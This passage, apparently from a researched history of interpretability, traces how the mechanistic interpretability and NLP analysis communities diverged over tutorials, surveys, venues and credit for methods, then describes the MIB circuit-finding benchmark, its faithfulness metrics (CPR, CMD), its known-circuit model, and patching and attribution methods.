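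Researchers agreed on topics but not on evaluation. Wiegreffe taught that a circuit should be small and faithful to the full model. But the closing slides list a "lack of standardized evaluation & benchmarks" among the field's weaknesses, and include the question of how to unify work from different methods and communities. Belinkov and colleagues had opened with almost the same complaint four years earlier.

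### Tutorials in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the big machine learning conferences were offering tutorials on MI too. In *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, Yao and Rai (2025) promised a "Beginner's Roadmap" covering techniques, evaluation, findings and applications. They followed the outline of a survey they had written with three colleagues, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). Both presenters came from George Mason University, where Ziyu Yao leads an NLP group, so the tutorial came at least partly from outside the MI community.

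At NeurIPS the same year, *Explain AI Models* (Zhang, Lakkaraju and Adebayo, 2025) described three research communities. Explainable AI traces a prediction to parts of the input, data-centric AI traces it to training examples, and MI traces it to components of the model. The presenters argued that the three share techniques such as perturbations and gradients and differ mainly in perspective. The NLP analysis community is not one of the three, though its saliency methods would fall under explainable AI and its work on neurons under MI. Newcomers taught this division might therefore never learn that NLP analysis was a community with its own history.

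Interpretability has also spread to neighboring fields. *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chen, Heuss and Eickhoff, 2026) introduced it to researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, at their European conference in Delft. ACL, the main NLP conference, lists six tutorials for 2026, and none is devoted to interpretability. The closest covers controlling what generative models know, including knowledge editing. One year's program is weak evidence of declining interest, since organizers can only choose among the proposals they receive.

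Israeli researchers had a smaller part in the tutorials than in running BlackboxNLP. Belinkov is the only presenter named above with a post at an Israeli university, and the July 2020 slides still listed the Technion as Belinkov's next position. Israeli research was more prominent in the material taught. Both 2024 tutorials covered research by Mor Geva and co-authors on how Transformer layers build up a prediction, and Wiegreffe's slides also cite *Amnesic Probing*.

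### The MI community's own guides

Mechanistic interpretability researchers taught newcomers mostly online. A 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describes the most accessible introductions as scattered across blogs and lists. One of these lists, Neel Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, ranks papers in four levels of priority and marks which sections to study and which to skip. It dates from about autumn 2022, judging by a remark that *Zoom In* was two and a half years old. Nanda also points out which papers are easy to replicate, and recommends one on toy models because the models are tiny, train quickly and come with code. Nanda wanted readers to redo the experiments, whereas the coding exercise in the ACL 2020 tutorial taught people to build a viewer.

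Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that popular MI guides often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Nanda's first list mostly fits this pattern. The oldest paper on language models in its top two levels is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from December 2021. The original list has only three items on language models from before 2021: a 2020 blog post on reading a model's intermediate predictions and, in the lowest level, a paper on the geometry of BERT's vectors and a survey of research on BERT. It includes none of the ten papers that the ACL 2020 presenters recommended. When Nanda added newer items six months later, he also put "Causal Mediation Analysis", the name of the method Vig and colleagues used, in the lowest level.

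The older work on Nanda's list was nearly all about images, so its readers saw a history that ran from image classifiers to Transformers and included little of the NLP research of 2016 to 2020. He explained this by writing of most academic interpretability research, "I rarely find insights from there useful in my work". He still recommended skimming a survey of it, partly as a check on his own overconfidence. One person's list can't establish what guides "often" do, and Nanda replaced this one two years later with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, which he called "massively updated".

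The EACL 2024 tutorial shows that a course on circuits could start with earlier research. Its online reading list, hosted by ILLC, a research institute at the University of Amsterdam, includes Pimentel's paper on probes and a 2020 BlackboxNLP paper that tested attribution methods on networks whose workings were known in advance. The two communities' lists overlap in places. For example, *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, appears in Nanda's list, the EACL proposal and Wiegreffe's slides.

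### Three surveys and their vocabularies

Survey articles last longer than tutorials and can supply terms that others reuse, as the 2019 survey by Belinkov and James Glass did for the NLP analysis community. The ACL 2020 presenters drew mostly on this survey and used its scheme for classifying challenge sets by task, linguistic phenomenon, language, size and method of construction. The 2021 and 2024 proposals both recommend it as an overview. Neither the EMNLP 2020 reading list nor Nanda's includes it, so it seems to have been the standard introduction for only part of the field.

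Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing classifiers is narrower. Its notation and the question of what to compare a probe's accuracy with had already appeared in the ACL 2020 tutorial slides. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the survey for criticisms of probing that they think also apply to newer MI methods, such as the logit lens, which converts a hidden vector from the middle of a model directly into a next-word prediction. Like a probe, the logit lens can show what is readable at that point without showing what caused the output.

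*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, the most ambitious of the three, offers a vocabulary for both communities. Mueller and colleagues sort methods by the kind of internal unit they treat as a cause, which they call a mediator, and by how they search for such units. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, the framework behind Vig's experiment. Changing "nurse" to "man" affects the probability of "she", and a neuron may carry part of that effect. In the simplest textbook version,

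total effect = *ab* + *c′*

where *a* is the effect of the input on the mediator, *b* is the effect of the mediator on the output, and *c′* is whatever takes another route. The indirect effect, the part that passes through the mediator, is *ab*. Effects inside a neural network rarely combine so neatly, so researchers estimate them by intervening.

In these terms, Bau's translation neurons, the attention heads in the Mary and John circuit and the features of a sparse autoencoder are three choices of mediator. A researcher can then ask which one suits a given purpose, even if the original papers share no terminology. The survey's 13 authors come from both sides of the field and include Belinkov at the Technion, Samuel Marks at Anthropic and seven people at Northeastern University.

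Describing methods in the same terms isn't enough to determine which works better, because two methods may use the same kind of mediator and still differ in their data, counterfactual inputs and measures of success. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommended developing standardized evaluations suited to different research goals.

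## Participants' accounts of the divide between the communities

To understand why two groups with such similar methods stayed apart, we have to rely on what the people involved have said, much of it in short social media posts. Programs and reading lists record only where people published and what they taught. The fullest collection of participants' accounts is in *Mechanistic?*, which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe presented at BlackboxNLP in 2024.

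Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote the main history of the split, both helped organize BlackboxNLP in 2022 and reviewed for it in 2023, so their account comes from one side. They thank two people from the other side for discussion and feedback: Chris Olah, who coined "mechanistic interpretability", and Neel Nanda. Their paper is still an argument, supported by posts they selected, and some of the events it covers were barely two years old when they wrote it.

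### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways researchers use the word "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, a study is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain at least part of how an input leads to an output. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies, causal or not. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability (MI) community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

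The table applies these definitions to five pieces of work. Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads as an example of the narrow technical sense and exclude behavioral tests from it. The other entries follow from their definitions.

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
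| Gender bias traced to neurons and heads (Vig and colleagues, 2020) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Logit lens (a LessWrong post, 2020) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Probes of translation models (Belinkov and colleagues, 2017) | no | yes | no | yes |
| CheckList, a set of behavioral tests (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) | no | no | no | yes |

Vig and colleagues intervened on parts of a model and measured the effect, which is as causal as most work in mechanistic interpretability (MI), but they did it outside the MI community. The logit lens only reads a prediction from a middle layer, yet it started on an MI forum and MI researchers use it widely. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "mechanistic" whether a method involves intervention.

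Some causality researchers want a stricter definition of MI that requires explanations to cover the complete causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads would not qualify, because it covers how a model continues a repeated pattern but not how it recognizes the pattern. This definition would exclude most early MI research, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that few people have adopted it.

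Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe in effect classify papers this way. They count a paper as MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI community or the associated AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. They count it as NLP if the lead authors have close ties to interpretability research at ACL.

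They sorted papers by the authors' networks, so they were almost certain to find that the two groups have different networks. Their claim that the methods overlap is more informative, because it could have turned out to be false.

### How the term moved from images to language

When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in 2020, much machine learning research was about images. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. For most of these researchers, interpretability meant saliency maps of pixels rather than words. Several groups had already published reasons to distrust saliency maps.

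In posts from 2024, Olah recalled that many colleagues at Google Brain were deeply skeptical of saliency maps. On a walk shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted skeptics like these to realize that he was doing something different and give it a second look. At OpenAI, he used the new term "mechanistic interpretability" for his team's goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

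So the term marked a real difference in method among people who studied images, but much less of one among people who studied language. NLP researchers had sometimes borrowed saliency maps, but they mostly studied attention, hidden vectors and single neurons, and some used interventions. When Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field where researchers already had similar objectives. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion a "historical accident".

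Some of the newcomers came from outside machine learning, and many came because they thought language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them could reduce the risk. From 2021 on, many entered through MATS, a training program for AI safety research. They discussed their work on Discord, Slack and online forums, where few NLP researchers took part. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, MI researchers may have taken this absence for a lack of interest, when many people in NLP didn't know the MI community existed.

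Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that culture came to separate the two groups more than method did. They acknowledge some differences in subject matter. NLP researchers are more likely to use linguistics and formal language theory, while MI researchers have paid more attention to circuits and to how a model changes during training. But the original technical boundary has largely disappeared. MI researchers now use attribution patching, for instance, which relies on gradients, as did many of the saliency maps that Olah wanted to move away from.

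### Complaints about rediscovery

Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected date from 2023, when MI researchers had begun to publish at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov described a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their internal representations as "important work". But he wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years, including direct precedents and improved baselines.

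The missing baselines are a more serious problem for shared standards than the missing citations. Failing to cite earlier work is unfair to the people who did it, but comparing a new method only with weak alternatives can make it look like an advance when it isn't one.

Shauli Ravfogel, who co-wrote *Amnesic Probing*, wrote that many of the claims in a post on autoencoders "were published in the past", and that the lack of acknowledgment was "not atypical". Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

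These are brief public posts, which people don't usually write when they are satisfied with a paper. Readers can check the claim behind them against the literature. The table lists some of the precedents that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite.

| Work popular in MI | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Vig and colleagues (2020); Geiger and colleagues (2020) |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models (2023) | SPINE, a method for making word vectors sparse (2018) |
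| Induction heads (2022) | Studies of what single attention heads do in BERT and translation models (2019) |
| Steering a model by adding a vector to its hidden states (2023) | Steering vectors extracted from language models (2022); arithmetic on word vectors (2013) |
| Linear probes for whether a statement is true (2023, 2024) | Probes for linguistic properties (since 2016) |

Activation patching is a clear case of misplaced credit. Two groups applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, but Nanda's 2022 guide to MI attributed it to ROME, a method from 2022 for editing facts stored in a model. One of the 2020 groups, led by Atticus Geiger, published its paper at BlackboxNLP. Belinkov co-authored both the other 2020 paper, by Vig and colleagues, and the ROME paper. Nanda's guide also counted activation patching as MI but did not count ROME, which uses it.

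Later work still added to these precedents. SPINE worked on a single fixed vector for each word, while the autoencoders of 2023 decomposed a language model's activations as it processed text. Earlier studies had described attention heads one at a time, and Olsson and colleagues explained how pairs of heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this result excited the NLP community too.

Some critics allowed for this. Ravfogel made an exception for "the autoencoder bit", but suspected that many of the findings didn't need it. Yoav Artzi, who was reminded of a 2014 paper on word vectors, thought the ability was probably not new but granted that current models are probably much better at it. The complaints about credit and comparison are more convincing than the claim that MI found nothing new.

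### How MI researchers describe their field

The main account from the MI side comes from Nanda. When AXRP (2023), a podcast about risks from AI, interviewed him that February, he had left Anthropic and was doing independent research and writing material to help build the field. As one of MI's chief promoters, he too had an interest in how people saw it.

Nanda's best argument concerns the aim of the research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for newcomers, Nanda (2024) said the field's core hypothesis is that "models learn human-comprehensible algorithms". Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for making these algorithms legible, so researchers have to reverse-engineer them rigorously enough to avoid "tricking ourselves".

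Anyone who accepts this hypothesis has reason to be dissatisfied with much of the older work. A probe can correctly show that a translation model encodes tense without revealing the algorithm the model uses to choose the tense. Researchers who want to find the algorithm might reasonably prefer reviewers who want that too. However, this argument works best for the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic", and much of the MI community's work doesn't meet that definition.

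In his 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that MI "feels distinct" from the rest of interpretability, citing its culture, its "research taste" and its way of judging evidence rather than a technical definition. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, he called it a "weird flavor of AI interpretability". Outsiders can't easily check a claim about taste or use it to decide whether their own work belongs. But shared taste can help a young field by letting people agree on which problems are promising before anyone knows how to measure success.

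Some MI researchers wanted to rely on more than taste. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves called for clarifying concepts and setting standards in their 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, much as BlackboxNLP's founders had in 2019.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the MI community with making interpretability popular, and write that nobody should take the community's energy for granted. They also explain why NLP researchers began to use the label. Students were asking for MI projects, and charities associated with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for MI research. At some elite universities, student societies discussed the subject over dinner, with free pizza.

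### Where to publish, and the 2023 panel

Until mid-2023, most MI researchers posted their work on blogs and forums, which was fast and reached the audience they most wanted. Some in the alignment community argued against publishing MI research at all, because it might help others build more powerful and dangerous AI. Peer review at a large conference did not appeal to people who held that view.

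In 2023 Nanda reported that he was rewriting a study of grokking for a peer-reviewed venue, to "better fit academic interests and language". In grokking, a small network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorized its training examples. He called the rewriting "a bunch of effort" but hoped it would interest academics in mechanistic interpretability.

Belinkov wanted such papers to come to NLP venues, and wrote in a public post that year, "We are interested!" He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. He argued that even people who disagreed with other approaches should submit, because meeting at common conferences would help the community grow.

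One obstacle was ACL's own policy of restricting when authors could post signed preprints of papers under review, a real drawback for researchers used to sharing results immediately. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the policy "a discouraging factor" and note that ACL had dropped it by 2024. Some people in NLP resented it too. In a 2023 post, Michael Saxon complained that many people who study language models don't engage with the ACL literature, and he criticized policies that made it harder for early-career researchers in NLP to publicize their work than for those at machine learning conferences.

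The rule can't be the whole explanation. According to ACL's page for BlackboxNLP 2023, authors could submit papers already posted as preprints, regardless of when they had posted them. MI researchers could therefore have sent papers to that edition without delaying their release, although some may have assumed that the usual ACL policy applied.

That year's workshop closed with an hour-long panel on mechanistic interpretability. The organizers invited MI researchers, and the panel discussed the divide between the communities. The 2023 proceedings thank the panelists without naming them, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's footnotes attribute only one position to a particular speaker, Nanda, who conceded that MI researchers' growing engagement with general machine learning conferences had not extended to the specialized NLP tracks and venues.

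Nanda, a leading member of the community Saphra and Wiegreffe were criticizing, publicly accepted their claim about venues, which makes it the best-supported part of their account. But this one concession is a poor record of an hour's discussion, and it doesn't show what he thought of the reasons.

The panel seems to have had little effect by the following year. In the slides for their 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe say that MI researchers "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". The two also ask for a show of hands from audience members who identify with each community, but the slides give no count.

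MI researchers had meanwhile set up their own meetings. Barez, Chan and colleagues, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, announced a one-day meeting at ICML in July 2024 on reverse-engineering the algorithms that networks learn. It made sense not to hold it at an NLP conference, because MI also covers networks unrelated to language. Manifund's *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a proposal for another meeting, says that most interpretability research was moving to language models and leaving a gap in the understanding of vision models. A paper about circuits in a language model, though, could have been submitted to either community's venues.

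The separate workshops were open to NLP researchers. Geva was one of the ICML organizers, and David Bau, a BlackboxNLP keynote speaker in 2022, gave the opening talk. *Mechanistic Interpretability Social*, by Gabriele Sarti and Prakash, invited people at ICLR, another machine learning conference, to an informal gathering in 2024. Sarti had reviewed for BlackboxNLP in 2023 and would soon help organize it.

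### Whether the divide has closed

The label "mechanistic interpretability" has spread further than the meetings have. In a July 2023 talk, *Two Views of LM Interpretability*, Wiegreffe (2023) divided research on language models into "Prompting + Querying" and "Mechanistic Interpretability". This use of the label is close to its broad technical meaning, and it comes from someone in the NLP community more than a year before *Mechanistic?*. Mueller and colleagues' survey was subtitled a history, survey and theoretical grounding of "causal interpretability" in 2024, but the later version is a survey of "Mechanistic Interpretability".

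Researchers who share a label may not notice that they disagree about other words. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of "feature", which in NLP has long meant a property that represents a piece of text, whether a person designed it or a network learned it. In MI it often means a single unit of a sparse autoencoder.

Researchers have also argued about the word "illusion". Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues applied it to findings where a direction in a model's hidden vectors affects the output only when someone intervenes on it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such findings can reveal real structure in the model. Nanda and Geiger co-wrote the first paper, and Geiger also co-wrote the reply, so at least in this dispute, the two sides were not separate communities.

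Large collaborations now also include researchers from both communities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofit groups and several universities. They include Nanda, as well as Bau and Geiger, who had both presented work at BlackboxNLP.

The aims of prominent MI researchers have changed the most. In July 2025 Nanda, by then head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". He called them "really simple" and "really boring", but said they work. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarized his position as a retreat from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. Nanda now thought detecting most of the concepts a model uses, most of the time, would be useful if other safety methods filled the gaps.

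That December Nanda's team formally announced the change in two blog posts, which he put online and presented to an audience the next day. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described a move toward tasks on which researchers can test whether a technique helps with safety problems in today's models. The move weakens the argument for separate reviewers, which depended on the more ambitious aim. It also brings part of MI closer to the NLP tradition of judging methods by measurable performance.

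By 2026 some people in AI safety had come to use "mech interp" for any use of a model's internals to understand or predict its behavior, and "ambitious mech interp" for reverse engineering. That year's MI workshop at ICML included work on linear probes, and the 2025 NeurIPS workshop had a similarly broad scope. Under this usage, most of what NLP researchers have published about the internals of language models since 2016 would count as MI.

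Nanda's remarks about probes are evidence that the methods have converged. But they concern whether probes work, and researchers can adopt a technique without citing the people who developed it or using their controls. Nanda is also only one researcher, though an influential one. The complaints of 2023 were about credit, baselines and venues, and a broader definition of "mechanistic" doesn't by itself settle any of them.

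## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: design and the comparison of circuit methods

By 2025 researchers had developed many ways to search for circuits but had no common way to compare them. Papers on new methods tended to cover one or two tasks and one or two models, and each team chose its own measure of success. A few benchmarks existed, but each covered a single class of methods, such as sparse autoencoders, or a small set of tasks. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to score competing methods in the same way on the same tasks and models.

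MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. In the other track, it has to find where a model represents a specific concept, such as the "carry the one" step in addition.

### Authors and funders

The version of MIB published at ICML in July 2025 lists seven of its 23 authors at the Technion: Dana Arad, Tal Haklay, Yaniv Nikankin, Hadas Orgad, Anja Reusch, Martin Tutek and Yonatan Belinkov. The April preprint also lists Aaron Mueller there, before Mueller's move to Boston University. According to the preprint's list of contributions, Belinkov alone conceived the benchmark, and Mueller, Atticus Geiger and Sarah Wiegreffe led the tracks. The ICML version lists none of these three at the Technion.

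The benchmark's funding came from sources close to both communities. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, supported Geiger, Belinkov, David Bau and Nikhil Prakash. AI Safety Support funded two other authors, and an OpenAI grant program for research on controlling very capable AI funded one. More conventional academic sources included the European Research Council, the Azrieli Foundation and the Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program. The team also thanked Neel Nanda, a leading member of the MI community, for ideas and feedback at an early stage.

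### Tasks, models and data

Mueller and colleagues picked two tasks because researchers had studied them heavily and two because they had not. The familiar ones are the Mary and John task, known as indirect object identification, and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The newer ones are simple multiple-choice questions whose prompt contains the answer ("Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?") and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions such as "How does a tiger get stripes?" The team worried that if everyone studied the same tasks, methods would improve only on those tasks.

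| Task | Training examples | Examples in each test set | Models in the circuit results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 1,000 | GPT-2 small, Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| Addition | 34,400 | 1,000 | Llama |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 1,000 | Llama |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, easy questions | 2,251 | 1,188 | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, challenge questions | 1,119 | 586 | Llama |

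The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Anyone can download them, and all are small compared with commercial systems. The table has gaps partly because there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability a model lacks. GPT-2 small, for example, gets at most 10 percent on any task except indirect object identification. The team also left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic results because those models split numbers into separate digits. This leaves eleven model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction as one task, as the main results do.

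Llama is the largest of the four models but does worst on the Mary and John task when it can answer freely, at 71 percent. When the models have to choose between the two names, all four score 100 percent. The circuit scores depend only on a model's preference between two answers, so accuracy on the two-name choice is the relevant measure.

Each example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs. Indirect object identification has eight, and the circuit track uses the one that swaps the name before the verb, so that "John gave" becomes "Mary gave". For arithmetic, the team mostly replaced both numbers at random, changing "The sum of 27 and 64 is" to "The sum of 42 and 29 is". The counterfactuals for multiple-choice and science questions move the right answer to another position or relabel the options.

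Users develop a method on the training and validation data and can check it on the public test set as often as they like. For the leaderboard, they upload either an importance score for every component or nine circuits of prescribed sizes, and the organizers evaluate these on the private test set. The circuit leaderboard shows an ordinary average and a second average taken after each result is converted to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)). The conversion keeps one very large result from dominating the average, but it also shrinks differences between high results. Improving a task's result from 1 to 2 adds 0.15 to its contribution, while improving it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.07.

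### From one circuit to a score for a method

MIB treats a model *N* as a network of nodes and edges. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit *C* is a subset of these nodes and edges. To test it, the evaluator runs the model on the original sentence but replaces the values on edges outside the circuit with those from the changed sentence. If the circuit contains the parts the model needs to produce the original answer, the model should still give that answer.

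The quantity *m* is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer to the original sentence minus its score for the right answer to the changed one. Faithfulness is then

*f* = (*m(C)* − *m(∅)*) / (*m(N)* − *m(∅)*)

where ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every edge carries values from the changed sentence. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3.5. With the empty circuit, the model in effect reads the changed sentence and prefers "John" by about as much, so *m(∅)* is −3.5. If a circuit restores a preference for "Mary" of 1.75, its faithfulness is (1.75 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.75. A circuit that leaves the model undecided between the two names already gets 0.5.

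Faithfulness describes one circuit, whereas Mueller and colleagues wanted to judge the methods that find circuits. A method usually ranks edges by importance, and the researcher decides where to cut the list off. A generous cutoff can make a poor ranking look good. MIB therefore tests each method at ten sizes, with circuits that hold 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the edges. If *k* is the share of edges and *C_k* the circuit of that size, the two scores are

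CPR = ∫₀¹ *f(C_k)* d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f(C_k)*| d*k*

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, where the circuit and the full model behave alike. The evaluators estimate both areas by joining the ten measured points with straight lines.

Suppose *f* stays at 0 until the circuit holds half the edges and then rises linearly to 1. The area under the curve is a triangle with base 0.5 and height 1, so CPR is 0.25. CMD is the rest of the unit square, 0.75. Random circuits score close to this, with a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 and a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32. Even a method that finds nothing gets a CPR of about 0.25, because the circuit with 100 percent of the edges is the model itself and always has a faithfulness of 1.

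The two scores correspond to the two older meanings of "faithfulness". One meaning credits only the helpful parts of the model, while the other credits every part with an effect. Some papers had found circuits using one meaning and evaluated them using the other. Suppose a head lowers the score of the right name, "Mary". A researcher who wants to know how the model succeeds can leave that head out, and the remaining circuit may then favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. A researcher who wants to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes, has to keep the head. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for the first researcher and CMD for the second.

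Leaving out harmful parts also lets CPR exceed 1. The highest CPR is 3.20, for Gemma on indirect object identification. The full model contributes 0.25 of that, so the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of nearly 4. This means that, compared with the empty circuit, they shift the answer almost four times as far as the whole model does. CMD counts the same overshoot as an error. The team therefore built circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest importance scores, and circuits for CMD from those with the largest absolute scores.

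### How much weight small circuits get

Researchers look for circuits because a small part of a model is easier to understand than the whole. But size runs along a linear axis in both scores, so circuits with more than 20 percent of the edges fill 80 percent of it. The weight of each measured circuit follows from MIB's ten sizes and the straight lines between them:

| Share of the model's edges | Weight in CPR and CMD (%) |
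|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 percent (five circuits) | 3.4 |
| 5 percent | 4 |
| 10 percent | 7.5 |
| 20 percent | 20 |
| 50 percent | 40 |
| 100 percent (the full model) | 25 |

The circuit with half of all edges accounts for 40 percent of the CMD score. A method whose five smallest circuits recovered nothing, and whose larger ones matched the model perfectly, would get a CMD of 0.03. Several of the best results in MIB are about that low. They may well come from methods that also find good small circuits, but we can't tell from the CMD alone.

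Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Slaying the Hydra*. They compare two methods for finding the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in Qwen3. The first recovers the behavior with few components, while the second needs more and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both rank the second method higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measure circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as going from 25 to 50, and this ranks the first method higher. Their measure seems closer to what most people want from a circuit. It could also be applied to MIB's existing data, since the benchmark's ten circuit sizes are already spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

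*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which introduces a method that tries to account for how components affect one another, makes a different complaint. It argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components. Such methods include these components in the circuit because their scores are large, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD. The complaint is fair for circuits that include a harmful component before the helpful ones it works against, but it is weaker for larger circuits. The full model contains the harmful components too, so a circuit with both kinds should behave more like the model than one that leaves the harmful ones out.

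The team also had to define size for circuits made of different units. Some methods choose edges, others whole nodes, and others neurons. Mueller and colleagues convert everything to edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and if a circuit includes only some of a node's neurons, each of those edges counts as the corresponding fraction:

|*C*| = Σ |*N_u* ∩ *N_C*| / |*N_u*|

The sum runs over the edges (*u*, *v*) in the circuit. *N_u* is the set of neurons in node *u*, and *N_C* is the set of neurons in the circuit. If a circuit includes 192 of a node's 768 neurons, each outgoing edge counts as a quarter of an edge. Without a rule like this, node-level circuits would have an unfair advantage. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), scoring a circuit by its source components can make it look better than it is, because those components can use connections that the method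 never identified. In MIB, such a circuit can still use those connections, but they count toward its size.

### A model with a known circuit

A circuit with perfect faithfulness could still be missing parts that the model uses. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers want a circuit to reproduce the model's behavior, contain everything the model uses for the task, and contain little else. CPR and CMD measure how well a circuit reproduces the behavior and, to some extent, how small it is. Checking that nothing is missing requires knowing which parts the model uses, and nobody knows this for an ordinary language model.

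Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a fifth model to contain a circuit they had chosen. They followed *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 small Transformers with known circuits that two of MIB's authors, Rohan Gupta and Iván Arcuschin, had helped create. *InterpBench* assigns each step of an algorithm to a component, then trains the network while swapping internal values between inputs. The training rewards the network for responding to each swap as the algorithm would and penalizes any effect from components outside the circuit. The resulting network is less artificial than one with hand-set weights, although a person still chooses the algorithm.

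MIB's version does a simplified form of the Mary and John task. It has six layers with four heads each and hidden vectors of 64 numbers, and took 70 hours to train on one graphics processor. MIB scores methods on this model by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

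### The methods

The most direct method, exact edge patching, applies activation patching to one edge at a time and records how much *m* changes. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers can take input from any component in an earlier layer, and these connections alone make more than 11,000 edges. Each edge requires a separate run of the model on every example.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the estimate is

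(*a_u* − *a′_u*) · ∂*m*/∂*a_v*

where *a_u* and *a′_u* are the outputs of *u* on the original and the changed sentence, and the second factor is the slope of *m* with respect to the input of *v*. The number of runs no longer depends on the number of edges. But the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one value to the other, which is often false.

Suppose *m* rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 2, and stays at 1 after that. The activation is 5 on the original sentence and 0 on the changed one, so exact patching lowers *m* by 1. The curve is flat at 5, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 5 × 0 = 0 and misses the edge. Integrated gradients instead average the slope at several points along the way. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the slopes are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the estimate is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which matches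 exact patching.

MIB includes two versions of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, each with five steps. The "inputs" version blends only the word vectors at the bottom of the network, and the network computes everything above them, which takes about five runs. The "activations" version blends the internal values of each layer separately, so the number of runs also grows with the number of layers, reaching about 60 for GPT-2 small. The team also ran attribution patching on nodes, with and without integrated gradients. In those tests they scored individual neurons, because a single whole node would often have exceeded the size limit for the smallest circuits.

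Information flow routes treat an edge as important if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input, on the assumption that the first contributed much of that input. The method doesn't use a changed sentence for comparison, and the similarity it measures doesn't prove that an edge has an effect. The scores of the edges entering each node add up to 1, so scores can't be compared across the whole network. To build a circuit, the team started at the model's output and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge connected to the circuit so far.

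Learned masks give each edge an adjustable value. These values are trained to switch off as many edges as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. MIB's version, uniform gradient sampling, tests many edges together, whereas patching and its approximations test them one at a time.

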